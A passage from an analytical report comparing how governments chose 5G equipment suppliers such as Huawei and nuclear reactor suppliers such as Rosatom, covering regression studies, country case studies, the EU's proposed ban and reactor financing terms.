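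A few countries were in only one of NATO and the EU, which helps to separate the effects of the two. Britain, Canada and Norway were in NATO but not the EU, and all three are on step 3 or 4. Austria and Ireland were in the EU but not NATO, and both stayed open to Huawei. These cases favour NATO membership as the explanation. Finland and Sweden were also outside NATO at the time, but they turned away from Huawei. They are home to Nokia and Ericsson, Huawei's two main competitors, and none of the models includes a variable for having a domestic supplier.

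The models also leave out the equipment a country already had, so they cannot separate lock-in from the effect of alliances. Huawei built most of Brazil's 4G network, for example, according to the appendix. In *The 5G Dilemma*, a survey of responses around the world, Tirkey (2020) thought Huawei's existing predominance helped it in Africa and Central Asia, along with growing Chinese trade and the lack of a clear American strategy there. If the countries with the most Huawei equipment also host the fewest American troops, some of the effect of old equipment will appear in the security model as an effect of troops.

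Christie and colleagues had good reasons for keeping the models small, and measuring Huawei's share of 70 national networks would take considerable work. Omitting that share is most serious for poorer countries. El Kadi (2025), who drew on 107 interviews about Huawei's efforts to adapt to local conditions in Algeria and Egypt, notes that there is still little empirical research on why governments in the Global South accept the company.

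### Smaller countries

The sample includes only the largest third of economies, so it leaves out nearly every small power, including several that had taken a position. Haxhixhemajli (2025) reports that Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia joined the Clean Network. Eswatini also joined, as the 60th member by the count in Connecting Africa's *Eswatini becomes first African nation to join Trump's anti-China 'Clean Network'*.

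Some countries joined the Clean Network without excluding Huawei. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Members of the clean network* lists 26 of the 27 EU members as members of the programme. The institute is named after Keith Krach, the State Department official who led the campaign. Christie and colleagues put three EU members, Austria, Hungary and Ireland, on steps 1 and 2, so at least two of the three had joined while leaving Huawei room to operate.

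Li's (2024) master's thesis, *Technology War Frontier*, extends the analysis to small powers. Li studied 185 countries and classified a country as restrictive if it had banned Huawei or joined the Clean Network. Thirty-six countries met this definition, far fewer than the Clean Network's own membership count. The other 149 include every country that had made no decision, so a small state with no 5G plans counts as having accepted Huawei.

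Li used a linear model, in which each coefficient is a change in the probability that a country restricts Huawei. Arms transfers from the United States raised that probability, and transfers from China lowered it. Most of both effects comes from whether a country received any arms. On Li's scale, a country that received one unit of American arms is about 15 percentage points more likely to restrict Huawei than one that received none, while going from one unit to 100 adds only 5 more points. The arms figures also include transfers up to 2023, after most of the decisions they are used to explain.

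Li's thesis supports Christie and colleagues' finding on security ties. Li also found no significant effect of trade with the United States. More trade with China, however, made countries more likely to restrict Huawei, which appears to conflict with Christie and colleagues' result. Li interprets this as protectionism by governments that fear relying too heavily on China.

Li's trade measure cannot support that reading. To remove the effect of economic size, Li used an estimate of each country's trade with China, based on its GDP, distance and continent, instead of the actual figure. Two countries with the same GDP, distance and continent therefore get the same value, even if one trades three times as much with China as the other. This makes the variable mostly another measure of economic size, and the result resembles Christie and colleagues' finding that larger economies were more restrictive.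 A test of dependence would use the difference between actual and expected trade.

Li's model has a more informative result on domestic politics, which Christie and colleagues did not test. Compared with the small group of countries whose assemblies elect a president, countries with parliamentary systems were about 18 points more likely to restrict Huawei, and those with presidential systems were about 19 points less likely. The presidential group also includes governments with unelected executives, so the result partly compares democracies with autocracies. It may also be another sign of Europe's influence on the results, since most European countries are parliamentary and Li did not control for EU membership in the policy model.

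Trade with China has a larger role in close comparisons of countries than in either regression. Ho (2025), in *5G securitization in Latin America*, compared Brazil, Ecuador and Costa Rica and concluded that trade and investment mattered to their decisions, while Chinese loans did not. Brazil depended heavily on Chinese trade and took a pragmatic position. Costa Rica, which is too small for Christie and colleagues' sample, had few economic ties with China, and the American campaign against Huawei succeeded there. Ho chose only three countries, all from a region with no NATO members, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. But an effect of trade should be easiest to see in this kind of region, because fewer governments host American troops or borrow from an EU lender, ties that would pull them away from China.

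## How individual governments decided on 5G suppliers

Christie and colleagues recorded where 70 countries stood on Huawei at one point in 2021. Studies of individual governments can also show the order of events and give some evidence of motive, such as what officials said in private. The order matters because a government that acts before anyone threatens it is probably not giving way to a threat. But a handful of cases cannot show how common a pattern is, especially when researchers pick large countries with well-documented debates. *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* (Krolikowski and Hall, 2023) compares Japan, the United Kingdom and Germany to develop a concept, and does not present the comparison as a test of it.

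### American and Chinese pressure

American officials directly warned both Britain and Germany about intelligence sharing, and in 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that relying on Huawei could "undermine the alliance".

Friis and Lysne (2021), in *Huawei, 5G and Security*, report that every NATO member in central and eastern Europe except Hungary signed a joint declaration on 5G security with the United States in 2019 or 2020, while Washington asked no western European government to do so. The declarations committed governments to exclude "high-risk vendors" but did not name Huawei or China. Friis and Lysne suspect that Washington was competing for influence in less settled democracies. Patron-client theory suggests that Washington may instead have approached these governments because they relied most on American protection against Russia and so were the least likely to refuse.

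Washington could also act against Huawei without any ally's consent. In May 2019 it put the company on a list of firms that need a licence to buy American products. A year later it restricted Huawei's supply of chips made anywhere with American tools, and this restriction changed British policy.

China mostly made threats about trade. Its ambassador in London hinted that Chinese investment in Britain might suffer, and its ambassador in Berlin threatened retaliation if Germany excluded Huawei. Krolikowski and Hall cite Australia, which openly banned Huawei in 2018, as a country that China then punished by buying less from it. But the heaviest Chinese restrictions on Australian goods came in 2020, after Australia had called for an inquiry into the origins of covid-19, which weakens the example.

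In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE, by name from new 5G installations. China promised "all necessary measures" in response, and even the chief executive of Ericsson, which stood to gain from the ban, criticised it. In July 2021 the state-owned operator China Mobile gave Ericsson about 2 per cent of a large 5G contract, down from about 11 per cent in the previous round. Nokia, whose home country Finland had not banned Huawei by name, won about 4 per cent after winning nothing in the previous round.

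### Japan's quiet exclusion

A government that wants to exclude Huawei has a reason not to say so if naming the company invites punishment. It may instead make what Krolikowski and Hall call a "non-decision decision", which avoids an explicit, definitive or singular choice of one option over the others. They argue that Japan left its decision unannounced, Britain attributed its to something outside its control, and Germany broke its into small steps. Each method gives the offended great power less to retaliate against.

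Japan settled the question of 5G suppliers in about a week. On 10 December 2018, officials announced that government purchasers would consider security risks as well as price. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said the same day that the aim was not to exclude any particular company. Japan's mobile operators then said they would not use Huawei in their 5G networks, without any public instruction to do so. On 14 December, the communications ministry published its criteria for allocating 5G frequencies, in which it asked operators to take the new purchasing policy into account and address supply-chain risk.

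The ministry could rely on a hint because it allocated the frequencies itself, and an operator that ignored the hint risked getting none. Britain and Germany lacked this leverage because they auctioned their frequencies. Japan also had little Huawei equipment to replace. Only one of its operators, SoftBank, used Huawei equipment in its 4G base stations, and worries about the cost of replacing it hurt the share price of SoftBank's mobile business when it was floated that month. The Japanese suppliers NEC and Fujitsu later gained orders.

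China hardly reacted. Abe told parliament in October 2019 that the policy did not target any company and was not based on an American demand. Outsiders cannot easily check the second claim because the government kept its reasons secret, which also helped protect it from Chinese retaliation.

In 2019 Norway's government required at least half of each operator's 5G base stations to come from countries with which Norway had security cooperation, but stressed that operators were free to choose their suppliers. Choosing Huawei would have meant using a second supplier as well, which is expensive, so no operator picked it for 5G. Friis and Lysne found no public complaint from Huawei or China.

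### Britain's evaluation centre and the 2020 reversal

Britain had more experience of inspecting Huawei's equipment than almost any other country. BT, its largest telecoms company, had installed the equipment across its network by 2007 after a minimal government review. In 2008 the security service MI5 warned that China could exploit weaknesses in the equipment to spy. In 2010 Huawei set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, whose engineers examined the company's products and advised British operators on managing the risks. Huawei owned and staffed the centre, but from 2014 an Oversight Board reviewed its work every year, with the government's head of cyber security as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

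In 2018 the board reported for the first time that it could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks to national security. Its 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security body, did not attribute these defects to the Chinese state. The inspectors had found careless engineering, which a hostile government could exploit, but no deliberate back door.

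Friis and Lysne doubt that any inspection could settle whether a back door exists. They cite an estimate that a full analysis of Windows would take one person 35 to 350 years of error-free work. Each update would require a new analysis. Antivirus software works by comparing a suspect system with a healthy one, but no healthy version exists if the manufacturer inserted the flaw. A buyer therefore has to trust the supplier for as long as it uses the equipment. They take the board's 2018 statement as confirmation that full inspection is impossible, but the board's complaint was narrower and concerned shortcomings in how Huawei built its products.

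The British government at first concluded that it could manage the risk of using Huawei equipment. In spring 2019 a leak from the National Security Council revealed that ministers meant to keep Huawei out of the core, the central part of a network that directs traffic, but to allow it in less sensitive parts such as antennas. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned in May that this could endanger intelligence sharing, but a parliamentary committee found no technical grounds for a ban. In January 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson's government confirmed the policy, limiting Huawei to 35 per cent of base stations and keeping it away from sites such as nuclear facilities and military bases. Pompeo urged Johnson to ban Huawei entirely, and President Trump reportedly made the same request by telephone.

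Opposition in Parliament did more damage at first. Thirty-eight Conservative MPs backed an amendment to exclude Huawei by 2023. The government defeated it, but by May the rebels and their supporters numbered about 50, enough to win a vote. They cited Britain's dependence on Chinese goods during the pandemic, Beijing's plans for a security law in Hong Kong, and the Oversight Board's warnings. They also argued that allowing Huawei even a limited role would make it harder to remove later.

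The same month, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on chips, which would force Huawei to replace many of the components in its products with ones made without American technology. In July the NCSC concluded that this would make the equipment less secure and harder to verify, and recommended that operators stop installing it once the rule took effect. The government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

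It is hard to tell whether the NCSC's analysis caused the reversal or justified it. Newspapers reported in May that Johnson's office was drawing up plans for a ban, several weeks before the NCSC published its findings, although officials may already have advised ministers privately. Friis and Lysne mention observers who attributed the reversal to political pressure. According to leaked minutes, Johnson's chief of staff, Eddie Lister, told a Huawei lobbyist in 2020, "We are caught", and described American and parliamentary concerns, though he had some reason to tell Huawei that the government had no choice. The rebellion and the American rule came so close together that their effects cannot be separated, but American warnings in 2019 had not stopped the government from accepting Huawei in January 2020.

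Washington had failed to persuade Britain that the British assessment of Huawei was wrong, but the American rule changed the equipment that Britain had to assess. Britain could not inspect components that Huawei had not yet chosen. The NCSC's conclusion could therefore be technically sound and still result from American policy. A country that relies on its own tests of foreign AI models could face the same problem if a great power cut off the chips or software that a developer needed.

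The evaluation centre helped Britain use Huawei's equipment for a decade and gave ministers an argument against a ban. Huang, Deegan and colleagues predict in *Varieties of public-private co-governance on cybersecurity within the digital trade* that a government will take protective measures when it sees a serious threat, low costs and an ability to act. Britain's ability to inspect equipment initially supported the milder measure of managing the risk instead of excluding the supplier. But ministers, not inspectors, decided how much risk to accept, and they had to weigh relations with Washington and a possible defeat in Parliament.

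The British case also fits the term "non-decision decision" only loosely. The government attributed its decision to the American rule, but a minister announced the ban in Parliament and named the company. China's ambassador responded by warning of "consequences" if Britain treated China as a hostile country. If an announced ban counts as a non-decision, then so does almost every case except those like Australia and Sweden.

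British operators began complying with the Huawei ban before the country had a law to enforce it. Parliament passed that law in November 2021, and the government did not send binding orders to 35 telecoms companies until October 2022. It also moved the deadline for removing Huawei from network cores from January to December 2023, after operators asked for more time, but kept the 2027 deadline for the rest of their 5G networks.

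### Germany's years of partial limits

Germany had much more Chinese equipment to replace than Japan. Krolikowski and Hall cite estimates that it made up 65 per cent of Deutsche Telekom's 4G network, 55 per cent of Vodafone's and 50 per cent of Telefónica's. Germany was also concerned about its carmakers, since Audi and Mercedes were selling about a third of their cars in China.

The German government also tried inspection. Huawei opened a laboratory in Bonn in November 2018 where the Federal Office for Information Security could examine its equipment and source code. The head of that office and Chancellor Angela Merkel believed the office could control the risk, and Merkel opposed excluding Huawei. The foreign ministry, the foreign intelligence service, every opposition party and some members of Merkel's own party disagreed.

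American pressure had mixed effects in Germany. German officials took the threat to intelligence cooperation seriously, and some of the intelligence about Huawei came from Washington. But many Germans found the American ambassador's interventions heavy-handed, and the United States had itself spied on German officials.

Germany made its decision in small steps. A security catalogue in October 2019 required suppliers to declare that they were trustworthy. In April 2021 the Bundestag passed a law allowing the government to assess suppliers on political as well as technical grounds, including whether a foreign state controlled them. Merkel had worked to keep the political test out, but members of her own party voted it in. Krolikowski and Hall expected these measures to make Huawei's participation increasingly unlikely.

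For several years, individual governments did not decide on 5G suppliers. The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear* (2026) reports that Huawei equipment was still installed at roughly 60 per cent of German 5G radio sites in late 2024. By then the German government had agreed a timetable with the three operators for removing critical Chinese components from their core networks by the end of 2026. The second stage, due by the end of 2029, covers the software that manages the radio network and leaves the antennas and base stations in place, though The Next Web describes it as a broader removal.

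Germany's position hardened after that. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the country would not allow Huawei components in its future 6G network. A year later the federal network agency was considering whether to class 5G base stations as critical for the first time, according to *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois dans ses réseaux* (Semlali, 2026), which relays a report in the business newspaper *Handelsblatt*. The change, still a proposal eight years after the public debate began, could exclude Huawei and ZTE from the largest part of the network.

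Lock-in explains the pace of these three decisions quite well. Japan had the least Huawei equipment and finished in days, while Germany had a lot and was still deciding. All three governments had security ties to the United States and moved towards excluding Huawei. The pattern may be a coincidence, since there are only three cases, but it suggests that alliances influence whether a government moves towards exclusion, and that the amount of equipment already installed affects how long the decision takes.

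### Countries outside the core of the US alliance system

Washington could not threaten to end an alliance with governments that were not its allies. The Strategist's *Cybersecurity and geopolitics* (2019) found that price and availability mattered more than geopolitical alignment in Southeast Asia's choice of 5G suppliers. The United States had no supplier of its own to offer, and Huawei had been in the region for about 20 years.

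**Malaysia** used both Chinese and Western suppliers. Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad said in May 2019 that the country would use Huawei's technology as much as possible because the company's research capacity far exceeded Malaysia's. On espionage, he asked, "what is there to spy on in Malaysia?" Two years later, under another government, a state-owned company chose Ericsson to build a single national 5G network. In 2023 Malaysia considered adding a second network, and American and EU envoys wrote to warn of the risks of letting Huawei in. The government went ahead, and U Mobile, the operator it selected, chose Huawei and ZTE. Malaysia had no evaluation centre comparable to Britain's, yet it found American warnings easier to disregard than Britain did. A government can evidently resist pressure without being able to test equipment itself, although it then knows less about the risk it is accepting.

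**Vietnam** at first avoided Huawei without banning it. The Strategist attributes this to long-standing worry about China and a plan to develop Vietnam's own technology. The military-owned operator Viettel had already built 4G base stations itself and worked with Ericsson on 5G. But Reuters reported in November 2025 that Huawei and ZTE had won several Vietnamese 5G contracts that year, the first of them weeks after the United States announced steep tariffs on Vietnamese goods. These contracts suggest that a country's position can change, though they were small, at roughly $20 million each or less, and the timing does not prove that the tariffs caused them.

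**The United Arab Emirates** kept Huawei equipment in its networks even though doing so put a major arms deal with the United States at risk. Its operators were already using Huawei when, in January 2021, it signed an agreement to buy F-35 fighter jets, drones and munitions for about $23 billion. American officials then pressed it to remove the equipment, partly because they feared that China could use it to collect information about the aircraft. The Emirates suspended the talks in December 2021, citing cost and restrictions on how it could use the jets. The Emirati AI company G42 later agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its own systems, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 did this for access to American AI, though replacing a company's servers is much easier than replacing national networks.

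**Brazil** had offers from both the United States and China. In 2020 the American ambassador warned of "consequences" if Brazil used Huawei, and the United States offered to finance purchases from Huawei's competitors. President Jair Bolsonaro's government expressed support for the principles of the Clean Network. Then the pandemic worsened, and Brazil needed vaccines from China. The communications minister visited Huawei's offices in Beijing in February 2021 and asked for help getting them. Later that month Brazil's regulator approved rules for its 5G auction that did not exclude Huawei.

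That sequence looks like an exchange, though Brazilian operators had also objected to a ban because much of their equipment came from Huawei. The government gave Washington part of what it wanted by planning a separate secure network for its own communications, with requirements that Huawei was unlikely to meet. A government could divide its AI policy in the same way, restricting the models its ministries use while letting companies choose their own.

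### The EU toolbox and the attempt to make it binding

From January 2020, European Union governments shared a set of recommendations called the 5G toolbox. It advised them to assess each supplier's risk, keep high-risk suppliers out of critical parts of the network and avoid depending on a single company. It did not mention China. Friis and Lysne connect the toolbox with a May 2019 meeting in Prague, where 32 countries, including the United States, agreed that buyers should consider the "model of governance" in a supplier's home country. Such language allowed a government to exclude Huawei without publicly siding with Washington against Beijing.

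The EU toolbox also allowed governments to do nothing. By January 2026, six years after it appeared, 13 of the 27 member states had taken concrete measures against Huawei and ZTE, according to The Next Web, up from 11 in early 2024. Austria's regulator approved the Chinese components used by the operator Magenta. Spain is a more important exception because it is larger. In late 2024, Telefónica renewed a contract with Huawei for its Spanish 5G core until 2030, although another operator, MasOrange, chose Ericsson.

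On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would replace advice with binding law. It would let the Commission designate whole countries as a cybersecurity concern and classify the suppliers they controlled as high-risk. The criteria for countries were mainly non-technical, such as whether companies had legal remedies against the state (CMS, *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*). Mobile operators would have 36 months from publication of the list of suppliers to remove the equipment (DLA Piper, *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities*, 2026). The most serious violations could bring fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (Clifford Chance, *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). The Chinese government said within days that it would take "necessary measures"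 to protect its companies (MLex, *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers*, 2026).

The proposal started a dispute about cost. Most published figures come from operators or their trade body, the GSMA, which have an interest in high estimates because they want long deadlines or compensation.

| Network | Equipment to replace | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate | Time allowed or needed |
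|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | All Huawei 5G equipment | Up to £2 billion | Government, 2020 | Until the end of 2027 |
| Deutsche Telekom | Existing Huawei equipment | €3 billion | Company papers leaked in 2020 | Five years |
| Drei Austria | Much of its existing network | Several hundred million euros | Company, 2026 | Several years |
| All EU operators | Chinese equipment | Up to €40 billion | GSMA, 2026 | 36 months, as first proposed |

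The British estimate, which Digital Secretary Oliver Dowden gave to Parliament, includes the cost of the earlier 35 per cent limit. Dowden also expected a total delay of two to three years in building 5G. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* (Huang, 2026) reports that the GSMA's estimate is about three times the Commission's. Part of any such gap depends on the deadline, because operators replace ageing equipment anyway and a ban costs them much less if they can wait until it wears out. The two Austrian operators quoted in Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move* (2026) asked for realistic transition periods and objective technical criteria.

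Germany and Spain led the opposition among governments to a binding ban, arguing that it would provoke China and raise the cost of the network upgrades that new AI data centres need. By the autumn, Germany was preparing wider restrictions of its own, so its objection was evidently to Brussels setting the terms and timetable. Spain had decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei mientras que España decide* (2026).

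Other member states questioned whether the EU had the power to pass such a law. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) links their doubts to *Elisa Eesti*, a case before the EU's Court of Justice about Estonia's restrictions on Huawei equipment. An adviser to the court, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, concluded that only member states can decide what their national security requires. If the judges agree, the Commission may struggle to justify a ban on security grounds, and supporters would need to present it as a rule for the common market.

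EU governments first asked for a more flexible deadline for removing risky suppliers from 5G networks, based on the level of risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*). At the end of November 2026, they removed from the draft law the power to designate countries. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, attributes the change to fear of Chinese economic retaliation. The draft still allows the EU to restrict individual companies and order the removal of their equipment, so Huawei could still be affected. It had not become law as of 3 December 2026.

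The EU's retreat resembles Japan's approach in 2018 because it keeps the means to exclude Huawei without publicly judging China, but the EU's move is more likely to be noticed. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU has already welcomed the change, while Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis argues that refusing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

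## How countries choose nuclear suppliers and accept their rules

A government that buys a nuclear reactor makes a much longer commitment than an operator that buys Huawei base stations. The two reactors that Kazakhstan ordered in September 2026 will need fuel made for their design, spare parts and trained staff throughout their 60-year design life. Nuclear buyers also accept inspections and restrictions meant to stop them from making weapons, and the Huawei dispute involved nothing equivalent. The nuclear record therefore shows both how governments choose a supplier and how they come to accept safety rules, which are often separate decisions.

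### Who supplies whom

Six countries supply nearly all the nuclear technology that crosses borders. *The international technological nuclear cooperation landscape* (Jewell, Vetier and Garcia Cabrera) covers 738 agreements, memoranda and joint statements on civil nuclear power from 2000 to 2015. About a third involved tangible work, such as building plants, supplying reactors and fuel, or handling waste. Among those with a clear supplier, Russia was the supplier in 46 per cent and had 35 client countries. France came next with 13 per cent and 16 clients. The United States and China had 10 per cent each, and South Korea and Japan 8 per cent each.

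The ranking of supplier countries was different for agreements that covered only training, regulation or safety. The United States took part in about half of those on safety and security, and Russia in 7 per cent. Many countries could therefore learn nuclear safety from the United States while buying reactors from Russia. Jewell and colleagues suggest that the American lead in safety work may be a legacy of the decades when the United States sold most of the world's reactors, and that it could fade as Russia's customers turn to Russia for advice too.

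The number of agreements a supplier has signed is a poor guide to its sales, because a memorandum counts as much as a power station. Energy for Growth Hub's *2025 update the global race for nuclear energy agreements* (2025), which extends the same data, still lists Russian memoranda with Finland and the Czech Republic. Neither country has cancelled them, although both have in effect stopped cooperating with Russia. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, had 73 projects in 29 countries, but many were plans that had made no progress for years. The largest, a South African scheme worth up to $76 billion, ended in a corruption scandal.

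At the start of 2022, Russia had 13 reactors under construction abroad, China had one and the United States had none (Bowen and Apostoaei, 2022, *Comparing Government Financing of Reactor Exports*). By February 2026, Russia had at least 20 in seven countries (CSIS, *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War*). Rosatom's chief executive told President Putin in August that the company was building 28 in nine countries and had agreements for 17 more (Aris, 2026, *Rosatom is building 28 reactors abroad and negotiating 50 more*). The 28 include small reactors and projects where work has barely started.

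Russia's dominance as a nuclear supplier is easy to exaggerate. Aris (2026), in *Russia and China dominate global nuclear power construction*, reports that Russia and China led or financed more than 57 of the 63 reactors begun worldwide in a decade, but that total includes the reactors they built at home. All eleven reactors begun in 2025 were in China or Russia, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Foreign suppliers began only about 33 reactors in the first two decades of the century, and because one order usually covers two or four reactors, governments made even fewer purchasing decisions. That is too few for a regression like Christie and colleagues', so most of what follows compares individual cases.

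### What suppliers offer

A nuclear plant costs billions of dollars and earns nothing until it generates electricity, often a decade after the first payment. The terms of the loan can therefore matter as much as the price of the reactor. Bowen and Apostoaei collected the terms of government financing for nuclear exports up to early 2022. Governments often renegotiate these terms, sometimes in private, so the current ones may differ.

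| Supplier | Buyer | Government finance | Interest | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Egypt, four reactors | $25 billion loan | 3% | 22 years |
| Russia | Bangladesh, two reactors | $11.4 billion loan | Variable, at most 4% | 20 years |
| Russia | Turkey, four reactors | At least 51% ownership of a project worth over $20 billion | Not a loan | Not a loan |
| China | Pakistan, two reactors at Karachi | Three loans totalling $6.7 billion | 1%, 2% and 6% | 20 years |
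| South Korea | United Arab Emirates, four reactors | $2.5 billion loan and 18% of $4.7 billion in equity | Not reported | 18 years |
| France | Finland, one reactor | Guarantee for €570 million of bank loans | Variable | 12 years |
| France | Britain, two reactors | 66.5% ownership of a project worth £22–23 billion | Not a loan | Not a loan |
| United States | China, four reactors | Up to almost $5 billion in loans or guarantees, which China did not use | Not applicable | Not applicable |

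The Chinese loans for Karachi carry an average interest rate of about 3.3 per cent, weighted by loan size, which is close to what Russia charged Egypt. France, South Korea and the United States could not easily match this because they had agreed through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to limit how generous their export loans could be. Under the rules at the time, a nuclear loan could last no more than 18 years, its interest rate had to follow government bond rates, and risky borrowers paid a premium at the start. Russia and China were not members and had not agreed to these limits.

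The difference was large for a borrower like Egypt. When Egypt agreed its loan with Russia in 2015, the US Export-Import Bank was charging about 3.4 per cent interest and would have charged Egypt a premium of 22 per cent of the loan. If Egypt repays the $25 billion Russian loan in equal annual instalments over 22 years at 3 per cent, each instalment is about $1.57 billion. On American terms, with the premium added to the debt, Egypt would have owed $30.5 billion and paid about $2.29 billion a year for 18 years, or 46 per cent more each year.

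An American loan would also have covered less of the plant's cost than the Russian loan, which reportedly covered 85 per cent. OECD members could lend up to 85 per cent of the cost of imported content but only 30 per cent for local content. If half the plant's value had been local, an American loan could have covered at most 57.5 per cent of the total cost.

France supported its British project through ownership, which the OECD rules did not restrict. Russia went further in Turkey with a build-own-operate contract. Rosatom is financing and building the four reactors at Akkuyu, and will run them and recover its money by selling electricity, some at a price Turkey has guaranteed. Turkey avoids a large debt but has little control. OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom’s nuclear technology exports* (2026), from a Warsaw research institute, describes how Rosatom dismissed a local construction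 contractor and brought in a Russian company. Russia also takes a risk, because it cannot remove the plant if relations worsen. It provided another $9 billion for Akkuyu in 2025, according to Turkey's energy minister. No other country is using the model yet.

Rosatom also sells most of what a newcomer lacks besides money, including fuel, operator training, maintenance and, for some customers, removal of spent fuel. Western vendors usually have to form a consortium to offer the same range. A country with no nuclear engineers may prefer to deal with one company, but it then depends on that company's staff to tell it whether the plant is working properly.

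### How long lock-in lasts

A country with a Russian-designed reactor can find another source of fuel if it has enough money and time, although it still has the reactor to maintain. Aris therefore goes too far in describing a reactor as a 60-year fuel contract with a supplier that the buyer cannot change. Ukraine once relied entirely on Russian fuel and replaced it with fuel from the American company Westinghouse, though the switch took more than a decade. The Czech utility CEZ has since signed contracts with Westinghouse, and even Hungary has signed with Westinghouse and the French company Framatome.

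The danger of a cut-off also depends on how much electricity the reactors provide. If Rosatom's plans go ahead, its reactors could supply 42 per cent of Hungary's electricity by 2040 and 34 per cent of Belarus's, but less than 3 per cent of India's. Hungary could not quickly replace that much power, while the loss would have little effect on India's supply.

Russia has so far made little use of this leverage. OSW notes that Moscow has not stopped nuclear fuel exports to put pressure on customers, although the state gas company Gazprom deliberately cut supplies to Europe from 2021. Bellona (2026), an environmental organisation that follows the Russian nuclear industry, argues that Rosatom has nonetheless become an instrument of the state, with industrial, strategic and political roles. Both views can be true, because Rosatom is still looking for customers and cutting off one would frighten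 the others. Russia's restraint means there is little evidence of how a government would behave if its nuclear supplier threatened it.

Countries with their own nuclear industries depend on Russia less with each order. Russia agreed to lend about 85 per cent of the cost of the first four reactors at Kudankulam in India, but only about half for the next two. China paid for its newer Russian reactors itself and will make their fuel under licence. In both countries, local organisations control the plants.

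A country locked in to a supplier for one plant can still choose a different supplier for the next. Turkey, for example, is considering South Korea for its second site and China for its third. Lock-in is also weak before construction begins. Finland's Hanhikivi project, in which Rosatom held 34 per cent, was still awaiting a construction licence when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the Finnish partner cancelled it that May. Hungary had not begun building its new Russian reactors either, but its government issued a construction licence that August.

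NATO membership does not explain the difference, since Hungary belonged to NATO and Finland did not. Hungary and Turkey are the only two NATO members on Rosatom's list of countries where it is building, and were the only two in Christie and colleagues' sample that stayed open to Huawei. That both governments departed from their allies' position on two unrelated technologies suggests that their attitude to Washington and Brussels mattered more than the formal alliance, though both also had existing ties to the suppliers.

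### Why Russia overtook the United States

American companies dominated reactor exports in the 1960s. One explanation for Russia's later success is that it had a stronger motive to sell reactors and a political system better able to support the sales. During the Cold War, both superpowers used nuclear technology to strengthen alliances and win over neutral countries. After 1991, the United States no longer had an equal rival, so it had less reason to compete. Once Russia decided to challenge American dominance, it had a reason to sell reactors because the sales gave it influence with little risk of military confrontation.

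Domestic politics then determined which government could act on its motive. American presidents who wanted to export reactors faced environmental lawsuits, public opposition and a Congress worried about nuclear weapons. A 1978 law required customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities and to ask American permission before reprocessing American-supplied fuel. The American share of reactor exports outside the communist world fell from 86 per cent in 1970–73 to 39 per cent in 1978–80. Soviet citizens could not organise against nuclear power until the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev allowed more open protest and opponents halted the industry's growth there as well. Under Vladimir Putin the government was again free to expand the industry, and in 2006 it set aside $54 billion for it, including $17 billion to build 12 reactors abroad.

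The industry's decline during Russia's more democratic years is good evidence for this explanation, because it comes from the same country under different political systems. But the Soviet economy was also collapsing, and the Chernobyl accident would have hurt exports under any government. In the American case, some of the decline came before the 1978 law. Bowen and Apostoaei cite an Export-Import Bank estimate, made on a different basis, that the United States held almost all of the non-communist market until 1965 but only 60 per cent by 1974, as competition grew from countries such as Germany and Canada.

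China fits the theory less well. It has an authoritarian government, state-owned reactor builders and plenty of money, yet by the end of 2021 it had exported power reactors only to Pakistan. France and South Korea, both democracies, sold reactors abroad through state-owned companies. Government money and ownership therefore seem to explain reactor exports better than autocracy does, although an autocratic government may find it easier to keep paying when the public objects.

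### Kazakhstan splits its orders

Kazakhstan took nearly 30 years to order a reactor. 365info.kz's *Казахстан подписал контракт на строительство первой атомной электростанции* (2026) describes a Russian-designed project that the country studied in 1997, another that a joint company with Russia began preparing in 2006, and plans in 2014 for two plants. None reached construction. In 2019 Kazakhstan's state nuclear company asked six foreign companies for proposals and received 13 reactor designs. It shortlisted Rosatom, the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), France's EDF and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power.

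President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan had promised to take account of public opinion, and voters approved building a nuclear plant in a referendum in October 2024. They did not vote on who would build it. In June 2025 the government chose Russia's Rosatom to lead an international consortium. Kazakhstan and Russia signed an intergovernmental agreement on 28 May 2026 and a construction contract on 3 September, but the project still needed Kazakh government approval, according to *Kazakhstan Signs Contract For Construction Of First Nuclear Power Plant* (Birbayeva, 2026).

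The contract covers two reactors with a combined capacity of 2,400 megawatts. Its price is secret, but the last official estimate for the whole project was about $16.4 billion, including some $2 billion for infrastructure, security and initial fuel. The head of Kazakhstan's Atomic Energy Agency, Almasadam Satkaliyev, has described a plan for Russia to lend 85 per cent. He expects construction to start in 2027 and the first reactor to open within ten years of that. Officials had earlier aimed for 2034.

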